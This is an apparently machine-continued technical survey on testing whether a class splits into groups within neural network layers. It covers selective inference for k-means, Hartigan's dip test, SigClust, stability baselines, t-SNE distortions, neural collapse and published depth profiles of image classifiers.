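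In the early layers, many loops appeared and soon vanished, which suggests that the prompts' relative positions changed quickly. Loops that appeared in the middle layers lasted longest. Many new loops appeared again in the last two or three layers. The researchers then removed blocks of five layers and tested the models on Winogrande, a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to. Removing early layers lowered performance almost to chance, removing layers after the middle hardly changed it, and removing layers near the end also lowered it.

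Groups within a class might therefore be least stable near the beginning and end of a language model. But the prompts did not come from one labelled class, and a loop can vanish while every group keeps its members. A direct test would apply the method to the members of one class and follow components instead of loops.

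## Checking that a split is real and finding what divides the groups

K-means returns as many clusters as the user requests, whatever the data look like. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, drew 100 points from a single Gaussian distribution, a round cloud that is densest at the centre, and requested three clusters. Across 2000 such samples, an ordinary significance test reported differences between the cluster centres far too often. K-means forms groups whose centres lie apart, and the test did not correct for this.

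Testing on new data does not remove the false differences. Chen and Witten clustered one set of points, assigned a second set to those clusters by position, and tested only the second set. They still found false differences, because sorting the second set by position also produces groups with different centres. Gao, Bien and Witten had reported the same problem in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (2020) for algorithms that build clusters by merging smaller ones.

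Training a probe to recognise the clusters is just as circular. *In Search of Meaning*, by Bíla and Farkaš, compares two kinds of classifier trained on the layers of a small digit-reading network. One kind was trained to recognise four named visual concepts, and the other to recognise clusters found by an algorithm. The cluster classifiers were more accurate, which Bíla and Farkaš attribute to clusters consisting of neighbouring points by construction.

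Chen and Witten correct for this by comparing the result only with data for which k-means would have returned the same clusters. In one example, two centres lay 4.37 apart. When Chen and Witten moved the clusters along the line between them, k-means returned the same clusters only at distances above 3.59. The observed distance should therefore be compared only with chance distances above 3.59. The method assumes that every unit varies independently and by the same known amount, which is unrealistic for most layers. It also tests for a difference between centres, and the two halves of an evenly spread class can have different centres without any gap between them.

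### Testing for more than one peak

A split class has dense regions with a sparse one in between, so its members should form more than one peak, or mode, when projected onto a suitable line. Hartigan's dip test checks for this by comparing the data's cumulative curve, which gives the share of members at or below each value, with the closest curve that a single-peaked distribution could have. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the two curves.

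*Incorporating User's Preference into Attributed Graph Clustering* (2020) gives the range of the dip as 0 to just under 0.25. The dip is usually compared with those from a flat distribution, because a flat distribution tends to produce larger dips than other distributions with one peak, so an evenly spread class should pass as unsplit. The test is weak at detecting small groups. If half the dogs lie at one point and half at another, the dip is about 0.25, but if the groups hold 5% and 95%, it is only 0.025.

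The dip test needs one number per observation, but a representation has thousands. *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) therefore applies the test to the distances between pairs of points. If four dogs are at positions 0, 1, 7 and 8, the distances are 1, 1, 6, 7, 7 and 8, so short and long distances form separate peaks. Distances that share a dog are not independent, so the standard p-value is only approximate.

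Another option is to project the class onto the line through the centres of its two clusters and check for separate peaks. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) warns that clustering can itself create several peaks, and the effect is large in a wide layer. If 100 points of pure noise in 2048 dimensions are divided at random into two halves, they form two peaks about nine standard deviations apart on the line through the halves' means, because each point pulls the mean of its own half towards itself. Fixing the line with one set of dogs and projecting a second set onto it solves this problem, and noise then gives a single peak. Unlike the failed test on new data described above, this one does not sort the second set into clusters, which would recreate the difference.

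### Comparing the class with a single Gaussian

SigClust, a test from statistics, compares a class with artificial data from one Gaussian cloud of the same proportions. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, describe the procedure:

1. Cluster the class with k = 2 and calculate the cluster index, which is the variation that remains within the two clusters divided by the total variation.
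2. Estimate the variance of the class along each of its principal axes, the perpendicular directions that run from the longest extent of the cloud to the shortest.
3. Draw many artificial data sets of the same size from a Gaussian with these variances.
4. Calculate the cluster index of each artificial data set.
5. Take as the p-value the share of artificial data sets whose index is at least as low as that of the class.

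The third step matters because the expected index depends on the shape of the cloud. For a large sample from one Gaussian, Huang and colleagues derive

index = 1 − (2/π) · λ₁/Σλᵢ,

where λ₁ is the variance along the longest axis and Σλᵢ is the total variance. If the longest axis holds 10% of the variance, the index is 0.94. If it holds half, the index is 0.68. An index of 0.7 would therefore be strong evidence against a single Gaussian in the first case and unremarkable in the second.

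A low p-value means that the class is not a single Gaussian, but not necessarily that it has split. On a single axis, a Gaussian has an index of 0.36 and a flat distribution 0.25, so with enough dogs SigClust will reject the Gaussian for an evenly spread class with no gap. Huang and colleagues accept this consequence of defining a cluster as a Gaussian. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) considers SigClust unsuitable for data that are not Gaussian and instead compares the data with a distribution that has one peak. Activations after a ReLU are never negative and often exactly zero, so this objection applies to many layers. A significant SigClust result is best read together with a dip test.

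The test can also go wrong when a layer has more units than the class has members, because the variances are then hard to estimate. Huang and colleagues found that the original version gave too many false positives when one axis had a much larger variance than the rest, and proposed a corrected estimate. The dominant units in transformers could create such an axis. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) found that the standard version can also miss a small group beside a large one. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) extends the comparison to hierarchical clustering, which suits classes that may have more than two groups.

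### Random samples of the same size

Joint clustering, which sorts the dogs together with the other inputs, needs another null baseline. One can draw random sets of inputs the same size as the class, ignoring labels, and compute each set's fragmentation score. Shuffling the labels has the same effect.

Suppose k-means sorts 1000 inputs into two clusters, and 50 of the 100 dogs fall in each. The table gives two possibilities for the other 900 inputs.

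| Other 900 inputs | Dogs | Typical random sample of 100 | Standard deviation of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 / 450 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 4.7 |
| 810 / 90 | 50 / 50 | 86 / 14 | 3.3 |

In the first row, the dogs have a largest-share fragmentation of 0.5, but so does almost any other set of 100 inputs, so their 50/50 division isn't evidence of anything particular to dogs. The clusters may reflect a property such as brightness that divides every class. In the second row, the smaller cluster contains 50 of the dogs but only about 14 members of a random sample, a difference of 11 standard deviations. The effective number of groups is 2 for the dogs and about 1.5 for a random sample.

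The second result still does not prove there is a gap, because the dogs could be spread evenly across a boundary that most other inputs are far from. Within-class clustering and the dip test can check whether there is a gap.

The random samples must be the same size as the class because small samples can fall into fewer clusters. It also helps to calculate the score for other labelled classes of that size, because random inputs are more varied than the members of almost any class and so make most classes look compact.

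### Subsamples, numbers of clusters and algorithms

A split that depends on a few photographs should disappear when some of them are left out. One can test this by clustering many random subsamples, each with, for example, 80% of the dogs, and using the adjusted Rand index to compare how each pair of runs groups the dogs they share. Athreya and Rosen drew ten random samples of photographs, and in every one the classes were poorly separated at layer 9 and well separated at layer 11.

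Stability scores need a baseline too. *M3C* tests consensus clustering, a widely used method that clusters many subsamples and records how often each pair of points ends up together. On simulated data without clusters, the results looked more stable as the number of clusters, k, increased, and the method chose ten, the largest number allowed. In *Omada*, simulated data from a single class had an average stability of 45% and a maximum of 55%. A stability of 50% may therefore not be evidence of a split. Running the same procedure on artificial data from a single cloud gives a score to compare it with. Even high stability does not prove there is a gap, because k-means will cut a long, evenly spread class near the middle every time.

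Changing k helps with this last problem, because a boundary at a real gap should remain as k increases. If dogs lie evenly along a line, two clusters meet at the middle, but three clusters meet at one third and two thirds of the way, so dogs on either side of the old boundary now share a cluster. If the dogs are instead at 0, 1, 7 and 8, a third cluster divides one of the pairs and the boundary between 1 and 7 remains.

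The choice of algorithm can matter as much as the choice of k. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) trained an image network on 13 broad classes, then clustered the photographs within each class to try to recover the four finer classes it contained. K-means and Ward clustering, which repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters, both reached a purity of 0.37. Single-linkage clustering, which is equivalent to counting connected components, reached 0.27, barely above the minimum of 0.25 for four classes of equal size. Finding no groups by counting components is therefore weak evidence that a class has none.

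### Other training runs

Two networks with the same design and training data can still differ, because training starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order. Nguyen and Kornblith examined how much this affects the groups within a class. They built their data sets from ImageNet with BREEDS, a hierarchy that groups things only if they look somewhat alike. They trained the networks only on the broad labels, such as "bird" or "furniture". They then clustered validation photographs from each broad class at each layer and compared the clusters with the finer classes. Their main score was adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one.

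The match was above chance but low throughout the networks. It improved greatly when they assigned the finer classes to the broad ones at random, so that a single label covered things with little in common. They suggest that a network then has to learn separate features for each finer class, whereas ordinary broad classes let it rely on shared ones. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why broad classes have this effect. In its simplified model, the features that a whole class shares occur more often in the training data than those of any one subclass, so a network trained on broad labels learns almost only the shared ones. A split may therefore mean that the label covers very different things.

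A vision transformer reached a lower maximum score than a ResNet-50, with both ordinary and random classes. This may be because the transformer had learned the task less well, rather than because of its design. It labelled 81.3% of the photographs correctly with ordinary classes and 72.6% with random ones, compared with 92.2% and 88.3% for the ResNet, although Nguyen and Kornblith describe the two designs as performing similarly.

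Nguyen and Kornblith then compared three training runs of the same network. The runs matched the finer classes about equally well at every layer but grouped different photographs together. Agreement between runs, measured by the adjusted Rand index, was low at most layers but high in the last few layers of networks trained on random classes, where the match with the finer classes was also high.

Two runs can have equal scores even if they cluster a class differently. Suppose a class contains equal numbers of beagles, collies, pugs and huskies. One run separates beagles and collies from pugs and huskies, and another separates beagles and pugs from collies and huskies. Each clustering gives one bit of information about the breed, so the scores are identical, but knowing a dog's cluster in one run does not help predict its cluster in the other. Both divisions are real in this example, but agreement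 could also be low because the clusters are arbitrary cuts through a continuous cloud of points. Comparing two subsamples within each run can distinguish these explanations. If the subsamples agree well, each network has a stable grouping of its own, and if they do not, the clusters are probably arbitrary.

Nobody appears to have published a direct repetition of this experiment with newer networks. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) applies a related check to the directions that a method called sparse coding extracts from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. It clusters these directions and tests whether repeated runs of the extraction give clusters of similar size and position. Agreement between runs depended on the extraction method, and the difference between methods grew as the clusters became finer.

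Repeating the training of a large language model is impractical, so a result from one model applies only to that model until someone finds the same groups in another.

### Correcting for many layers

Testing every layer raises the chance of a false positive. With twelve independent tests at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/12 ≈ 0.0042. If none of N artificial data sets scores as extremely as the class, the p-value is usually set to 1/(N + 1), so reaching the corrected threshold requires at least 239 artificial data sets.

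This correction is too strict, however, because neighbouring layers are similar and their tests are far from independent. A better one is to shuffle the labels, apply the same shuffle to every layer, and record the highest score across all layers. Repeating this with a thousand different shuffles gives the distribution of the highest score when the labels are random, and the class's own highest score must exceed 95% of these values. Each layer's scores should first be expressed in standard deviations from that layer's shuffled average, so that no single layer produces all the maxima. If the study covers several classes or values of k, the maximum should be taken across those as well.

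### When the groups turn out to be a continuum

In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) found no convincing clusters in the activations of DeepRx, a neural network that recovers the transmitted bits from a radio signal. They used HDBSCAN, a density-based clustering algorithm that can leave points outside every cluster. With an existing procedure for preparing the activations, HDBSCAN left between 59% and 97% of the signals unclustered, and the share grew with the size of the data set. When the researchers chose settings to reduce this share, nearly all the signals fell into one large cluster. Two measures of cluster quality were close to zero.

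A two-dimensional plot made with UMAP, a method similar in purpose to t-SNE, instead showed a continuous band, with the signals ordered by signal-to-noise ratio (signal strength relative to background noise). This makes physical sense because conventional receivers also adapt gradually to noise, without switching to a different way of working at any threshold.

HDBSCAN may have difficulty with activations of this kind, so the absence of clusters is less certain than it appears from these figures. The same procedure left 73% to 95% of the photographs unclustered in ResNet-50, even though that network was trained to separate a thousand classes. The ordering by signal-to-noise ratio is also uncertain, because it comes from the UMAP plot. A firmer test would be to predict the ratio from the original activations of new signals and check whether any range of values contains unusually few signals.

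If a labelled class of dog photographs varies smoothly from dark to bright, k-means will return a dark cluster and a bright one, and a fragmentation score will treat them as two groups. Plotting the photographs' positions against brightness describes the class more accurately.

### Why t-SNE and UMAP plots cannot settle the matter

t-SNE plots are a natural place to look for a split, but the distance between two groups in the plot reveals little about the distance between them in the layer. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that any plot with well-separated clusters can come equally well from data in which the clusters are barely separated.

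For each point i, t-SNE gives every other point j a weight of exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. It then divides each weight by the sum of the weights. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies each weight and the sum by the same factor, which cancels out.

Suppose two dogs in the same group are always 1 apart, and two dogs in different groups are always 10 apart. Every dog then has a silhouette of 0.9. Adding 10,000 to all the squared distances changes the distances to 100.005 and 100.499, and the silhouette drops to 0.005, but the possible t-SNE plots are exactly the same. This could happen if each photograph also varied along a dimension of its own, for example because of background details that no other photograph shares. The groups still exist after the change, but the plot doesn't show that they now account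 for a tiny part of the differences between the dogs.

Plots can mislead in other ways too. Bergam and colleagues show a plot with two clear clusters, although the distances between points in the data are nearly equal. In another test, they added a single point at the centre of two high-dimensional clouds, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot. Their proofs cover only t-SNE, but they cite evidence from cell biology that UMAP also distorts neighbourhoods and clusters. Tuononen and colleagues found that using UMAP before clustering gave erratic results.

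Earlier work proved that t-SNE will show clusters in the data if they are compact and far enough apart, so its plots are a good source of hypotheses. Hoyt and Owen saw two groups of bags in t-SNE plots, and the groups differ visibly in their handles, so a real difference is plausible. The width of the gap between them has to be measured in the layer itself.

### Finding the property that divides the groups

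Once a split has passed these checks, the next step is to compare the clusters with the properties recorded for each input at the start. Mutual information measures how much the cluster reveals about the property:

I = H(cluster) + H(property) − H(cluster and property together),

where H is the entropy in bits. Even unrelated groupings share a little information by chance, and more if they have many categories. Adjusted mutual information corrects for this:

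AMI = (I − E) / (½[H(cluster) + H(property)] − E),

where E is the average of I after shuffling. A property with many values, such as breed, can then be compared fairly with one that has only two.

The property that is easiest to interpret is not always the one that divides the groups. In the following invented example, k-means has divided 80 dogs into clusters A and B.

| Photograph | Cluster A | Cluster B |
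|---|---|---|
| Bright, outdoors | 27 | 3 |
| Bright, indoors | 9 | 1 |
| Dark, outdoors | 1 | 9 |
| Dark, indoors | 3 | 27 |

The clusters differ mainly in brightness. Their AMI with brightness is 0.53, while their AMI with setting is 0.11, which is still well above chance for this many photographs. Cluster A contains 28 of the 40 outdoor dogs and only 12 of the 40 indoor dogs because most outdoor photographs are bright. Once brightness is held constant, the setting makes no difference. Among bright photographs, 90% of both outdoor and indoor dogs are in cluster A, and among dark ones, 10% of both are.

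Holding every nuisance property constant therefore helps, meaning any property other than the one of interest that might divide the groups. One way is to compare only inputs with the same value of that property, as in the example. Another is to pair each outdoor dog with an indoor dog of similar brightness and cluster only the matched photographs. If two properties always occur together, neither method works, and separating them requires new or edited photographs. The randomised patch colours in the experiment with cats and dogs served this purpose.

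The property that divides the groups may not have been recorded, so it also helps to look at the photographs. Subtracting a photograph's distance to one cluster centre from its distance to the other shows which cluster it is closer to and by how much. Photographs with large positive or negative values are the clearest members of each cluster, and those near zero lie at the boundary. If the boundary photographs look intermediate, for example with the dog half in shade, the property probably varies continuously. If hardly any photographs lie near the boundary, a gap between the clusters is more likely.

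People can find a difference between almost any two sets of pictures. A good safeguard is to write down the suspected property, have someone who has not seen the clusters label new photographs by it, and check whether the labels predict which cluster each photograph falls into.

### Hidden subclasses with unequal accuracy

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, used clustering to find subgroups on which a classifier performs badly. They trained networks on broad labels, took the activations just before the final classification step and reduced them to one or two dimensions. They then clustered each class separately, choosing the number of clusters with an automatic rule based on the silhouette.

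Their most instructive case is a classifier that labels skin lesions as benign or malignant. They measured the chance that it ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one. It scored 0.957 on all the images, but about half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them very easy to classify. The score was 0.922 on benign images without a patch and 0.875 on those for which doctors had needed a biopsy.

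The clusters reflected these differences. The table compares each known subclass with the cluster that best matched it. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass that lies in the cluster. Sohoni and colleagues trained ten networks for the lesions and the birds, and five for the faces.

| Subclass | Share of its class | Precision | Recall | Training runs with such a cluster |
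|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign lesions without a patch | about half | 0.99 | 0.59 | 100% |
| Benign lesions that needed a biopsy | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 70% |
| Water birds photographed on land | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 100% |
| Blond men | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 100% |

The recall of 0.59 in the first row is low because the images without a patch often formed several clusters. Merging these clusters raised recall above 0.97. In seven of the ten runs, lesions that had needed a biopsy made up at least 77% of one of these clusters and less than 7% of every other cluster. Sohoni and colleagues had not known about this subclass beforehand and identified it from the image records.

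The birds and the blond men are weaker evidence of a split, although accuracy was lower on the worst subclass than overall (63.3% against 97.3% for birds, and 40.3% against 95.7% for faces). For these two tasks, Sohoni and colleagues clustered the images along a single axis, which measures how far each image lies towards the wrong side of the decision boundary. Their method therefore largely collected images that the network got wrong or nearly wrong. More than 80% of the images in the water-bird cluster were not water birds on land.

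A higher silhouette did not always mean a better representation. For the faces, activations from a different network, trained on a much larger set of images, had a lower silhouette than the classifier's, but they gave a cluster in which 93% of the images showed blond men. The number of clusters also affected the results. When Sohoni and colleagues used the clusters to retrain a digit classifier to do better on its worst subclass, accuracy on that subclass was 95.0% with two clusters per class, 96.3% with five, 94.4% with 25 and 90.8% with 100.

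Sohoni and colleagues used UMAP to reduce the lesion images to two dimensions before clustering them, so the clusters do not prove that there is a gap in the layer itself. The match with the image records is still good evidence that the network represents images with and without a patch differently. It is less clear that the patch itself causes the difference, because all the images with a patch came from a single collection and may also share a camera, a clinic or a type of patient. Digitally covering the patches and running the images through the network again would show how much of the separation depends on the patches.

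## What depth profiles look like in image classifiers and language models

A depth profile is easier to interpret when compared with published ones. In most image classifiers, the members of a class move closer together with depth, but studies disagree about which layers contribute most to this. Language models show different patterns because their training doesn't involve the kinds of classes researchers usually choose.

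### Neural collapse in the last layer

The best-known finding is neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues observed in the layer just before the final classification step. They kept training image classifiers that already labelled every training image correctly, and in that layer each training class shrank towards its mean and the variability ratio fell towards 0. The class means also moved to equal distances from the overall mean, and the angle between every pair approached the widest that all pairs can share, which has a cosine of −1/(C − 1) for C classes. Measured from the overall mean, this angle is 180° for two classes and about 96° for ten.

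New images behave differently. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, define collapse separately for training and test images. If hₜ(x) is the last-layer representation of image x after t steps of training, collapse on the training set means that

hₜ(xᵢ) → μ(yᵢ) as t grows,

where yᵢ is the label of image xᵢ and μ(yᵢ) is a single point for that label. For new images there is a strong form, in which every image reaches the point of its correct class, and a weak form, in which every image reaches the point of some class. The strong form is unrealistic. It would have to hold for training sets of any size, so a network trained on ten images would have to place every new image as well as the best possible classifier.

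Hui and colleagues trained several networks on five image collections until the training error was zero, and measured the ratio of within-class variance to the variance between class means. The training images became much more compact than the test images in every case, and the ratio for test images never became negligible. Even the training images did not always collapse fully, for example in the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

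When Hui and colleagues increased the training set from 12,500 CIFAR-10 images to 50,000, the test classes became more compact and the training classes became less compact. They expect the training classes to collapse in every case if training continues for long enough, so the looser training classes may only mean that a larger set takes longer to collapse. A held-out class that remains fairly loose in the last layer is therefore normal and is not a sign of a split.

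### Which layers make a class compact

*Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, by Parker, Onal and colleagues, extends these measurements to the earlier layers. Parker and colleagues measured only training images, using a six-layer fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. In most cases the variability ratio fell steadily in the early layers and then levelled off, while the angles between the class means kept widening through the whole network.

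The mismatch between the nearest class mean and the network's final answer levelled off later than the variability ratio, which the paper attributes to the class means continuing to separate. The mismatch reached zero well before the last layer for pictures of digits, but only in the final layers for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

CIFAR-100 was also an exception in that its variability ratio was noisy and did not fall significantly during training. Parker and colleagues leave the cause open, but the formula may be partly responsible. As noted earlier, directions in which the class means barely differ can dominate the ratio, and the means of a hundred classes can span up to 99 directions. The simpler ratio Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B) does not have this problem, so it would be a useful check.

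#### The constant-factor claim

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, propose a simple rule for the whole profile. Their measure, D, is the variability ratio without the division by the number of classes. If D₀ is its value for the raw images and D_l its value after l layers, then

D_l ≈ ρˡ D₀,

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for every layer. Taking logarithms gives log D_l ≈ log D₀ + l log ρ, so the profile is a straight line when D has a logarithmic axis. In nine networks trained on small pictures of clothing, the correlation between log D and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1.000.

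In one of these networks, with 20 layers, ρ was 0.818. Each layer therefore removed about 18% of the remaining D, so D halved every 3.45 layers and fell to about 2% of its initial value after 19 layers. He and Su report that the rule also holds for individual classes, so it is relevant to a profile for dogs alone.

The rule applies under fairly narrow conditions. It describes training images late in training. Before training, D may increase with depth, and early in training the first layers reduce it more than the later ones. In a 20-layer network, the straight line began to appear after 100 passes through the data. It did not appear without batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations using their mean and variance over a small batch of inputs. In residual networks, such as ResNet, it appeared only when He and Su measured once per block instead of after every layer. Measuring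 inside the blocks may therefore produce an irregular curve even in an ordinary network.

A network can also perform well on new images without following the straight-line rule. He and Su found some that did, and further training could restore the rule with about the same or better accuracy.

#### Reconciling the early profiles

A variability ratio that shrinks by a constant factor per layer also falls most in the early layers. Suppose the ratio is 8 at the input and halves at each of four layers, giving 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. The first two layers account for 6 of the total fall of 7.5, or 80%. The curve drops steeply and then flattens on a linear axis, but it is straight on a logarithmic axis because every layer reduces the ratio by the same proportion. A true plateau is flat on both, so it is best to use a logarithmic axis before concluding that the later layers do nothing.

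The choice of axis may explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Parker and colleagues conclude that the variance reaches its minimum partway through the network, whereas it would keep shrinking to the end if it shrank by a constant factor at each layer.

Studies also appear to conflict on the order in which layers change during training. Hui and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on 1000 handwritten digits and found that the last hidden layer collapsed first and furthest. The second collapsed later and less, and the first collapsed least. They present this as one preliminary result. He and Su found that the first layers learn faster.

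Both can be true, because one study tracks the level a layer has reached and the other tracks the improvement the layer adds. Suppose that, early in training, three layers multiply an initial ratio of 8 by 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The ratio falls to 4, then 2, then 1.8. The last layer has the most compact classes even though it reduces the ratio least. A profile of levels should therefore not be compared directly with a profile of layer-to-layer changes.

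#### Deeper networks and transformers

In *Are all layers created equal* (2025), Zhou, Jiang and Zhu tested the constant-factor claim on larger networks. They used ResNets with 18 to 152 layers and Swin Transformers, a type of vision transformer, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They summed the class-distance normalized variance over all pairs of classes.

In ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the classes became more compact at a roughly constant rate across the layers. In the deeper ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they became more compact in the early layers, stayed about the same in the middle and became more compact again near the end. Adding more layers mostly lengthened this middle stretch. ResNet50, ResNet101 and ResNet152 all reached about 95.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.7% for ResNet18.

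He and Su had already found that 20-layer networks ended with less compact classes than 8-layer ones on the clothing pictures. The most effective depth was 6 layers for handwritten digits, 10 for clothing and 12 for CIFAR-10. A long flat stretch in a profile may therefore mean only that the network is deeper than its task requires.

Zhou and colleagues found that ResNet layers were more effective than Swin layers at making classes compact on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but less effective on ImageNet. They also found that the improvement per layer was smaller for more complex data sets.

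| Study | Networks | Images measured | How compactness changes with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and colleagues | Fully connected, VGG11, ResNet18 | Training | Early improvement, then a plateau |
| He and Su | Fully connected and convolutional | Training | Constant factor per layer or block |
| Hui and colleagues | Three hidden layers | Training | Greatest in the last layer |
| Zhou and colleagues | ResNets and Swin Transformers | Test, at least for the ResNets | Strong improvement near the end, with a middle plateau in some deep networks |

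Zhou and colleagues used a different measure, different images and different networks, so their results do not show that depth alone breaks the rule. Applying He and Su's measure to ResNet152 on its training images would test this more directly.

#### Compact classes with the wrong labels

A contraction near the end of a network can come from the labels alone. Zhou and colleagues gave a share of the CIFAR-10 images random labels, trained networks on them and calculated the following ratio at each layer:

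memorization ratio = NC₁(clean data) / NC₁(noisy data).

NC₁ is the variance measure above, so lower values mean more compact classes. A memorization ratio above 1 means the network groups mislabeled data more tightly than clean data. The ratio increased with depth in ResNets and exceeded 1 in the final layers, but it stayed below 1 in every layer of Swin Transformers.

Earlier research cited by Zhou and colleagues found that last-layer representations can collapse even when all the labels are random. This limits the conclusion from the experiment by Ciceri and colleagues, in which randomly labelled classes hardly shrank in a small network. A larger network can evidently pull together images that share only a label. Compact training classes in the last few layers of a ResNet are therefore weak evidence that the network has found a shared property. Held-out images are a better test because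 the network cannot have memorised their labels.

### Broad categories separate before narrow ones

Variance measures how compact a class is but doesn't identify the classes around it. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2020) used density peaks to study these surrounding classes in ResNet152. The dataset was 90,000 ImageNet training images, 300 from each of 300 classes.

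| Layer | Groups of images |
|---|---|
| Input | Two main peaks, roughly light and dark images |
| 34 | One peak |
| 97 | Two main peaks, mostly animals and mostly artefacts |
| 142 | The same two peaks, with 97% of the images |
| 148 | Smaller groups, such as birds, insects, ships and buildings |
| 153 (output) | Peaks for individual classes |

"Nucleation" is a physics term for the sudden appearance of ordered regions, such as crystals in a cooling liquid, and the peaks for individual classes emerge in a similar way. Up to layer 142, on average at most about 10% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to its own class. Over the last few layers, the share rose to 72%. In ten other networks, including DenseNets and VGGs, the share also changed little for many layers, then rose sharply near the end.

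The division between animals and artefacts was far from complete, as the adjusted Rand index reached only 0.22. If two groups of equal size are sorted into two equal peaks, the index is about (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images in the matching peak. An index of 0.22 then corresponds to p ≈ 0.73, so roughly a quarter of the images would have been in the wrong peak.

These results suggest that in an ImageNet classifier, a split in the earliest layers may reflect brightness and disappear later. In the middle layers, a class such as beagles may share one large peak with other animals. Near the output, a broad class such as "dog" should split simply because ImageNet labels each breed separately. In the last layer, the dog breeds had their own peaks, but these remained connected by relatively dense regions, with similar breeds connected most closely.

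Neighbour-based measures need particular care around layer 34. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues found that a few very simple pictures, such as dots on plain backgrounds, were among the nearest neighbours of a large share of the images there. The most common one was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. A low share of neighbours from the same class may therefore partly reflect these pictures. Checking whether the same few images keep appearing as neighbours can help detect this.

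#### Gradual contraction and sudden grouping

The nearest neighbours of a class's members can change suddenly even when the class contracts at a constant rate. Suppose two large classes are each spread evenly over the activation of a single unit, with centres 1 apart. Over five successive layers, the width of each class is 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so its variance falls by a factor of 4 at each step. Where the classes overlap, half of a member's nearest neighbours belong to its own class, and elsewhere all of them do. The average share of same-class neighbours is therefore about 53%, 56%, 63%, 75% and 100%.

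| Width of each class | Variance of each class | Average share of neighbours from the same class |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21.33 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 5.33 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The share of neighbours from the same class hardly changes at first and then rises quickly, even though the class contracts at a regular rate. With hundreds of classes, the early values would be much lower and the rise steeper. Plotting log variance beside the neighbour measure shows whether the later layers really contract the class faster.

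The shape of the profile also depends on the data. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues found much smoother profiles for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, which lack ImageNet's many levels of categories. He and Su worked mainly with small datasets like these, so the straight lines they found may not extend to ImageNet.

### Structure that remains inside a class

A compact class can still contain smaller groups. *Intraclass clustering*, by Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer, examines these groups in more than 500 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100. Each broad category contains five narrower ones. The category of flowers, for example, contains orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. The researchers used four measures:

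- Unit selectivity compares a unit's activations for one subclass with those for the rest of its broad class: (μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₁ + σ₂), where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the two sets.
- The subclass silhouette shows whether members of a subclass lie close together compared with the rest of the broad class.
- Unit variation is the ratio described earlier, between a unit's standard deviation within a class and over all images.
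- Distance variation is the standard deviation of the pairwise cosine distances within a class divided by the same quantity for all images.

Only the first two require subclass labels. Distance variation is more sensitive to a split than average distance, at least in simple cases. The split dogs at −1, −1, 1 and 1 have the same variance as the evenly spaced dogs in the earlier example, but the standard deviation of their pairwise Euclidean distances is 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the evenly spaced ones. A few distant outliers can also raise this standard deviation, so a high value still needs checking.

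#### More structure and better accuracy

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer used the Kendall coefficient to compare each measure's ranking of networks with their ranking by accuracy on new images. The coefficient is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of networks, 0 if they agree on half the pairs and −1 if they disagree on all. Ignoring ties, a coefficient of 0.7 means that the rankings agree on 85% of pairs. To reduce the influence of any one training choice, they calculated the coefficient separately for changes in each of eight settings, such as learning rate and network width, and averaged the results.

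| Measure | ResNets, 20 broad classes | ResNets, 100 classes | VGGs, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit selectivity | 0.71 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Subclass silhouette | 0.70 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Unit variation | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Distance variation | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

The last row shows sharpness measures for comparison. These describe how strongly small changes to a network's weights affect its error, and they were the most promising predictors in an earlier large study. All four measures of structure within classes predicted accuracy better than sharpness did.

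Most of the networks had close to 100% accuracy on their training images, so they differed mainly in their accuracy on new ones. Networks with more structure inside their classes were generally more accurate on new images, even though training did not reward them for distinguishing roses from tulips.

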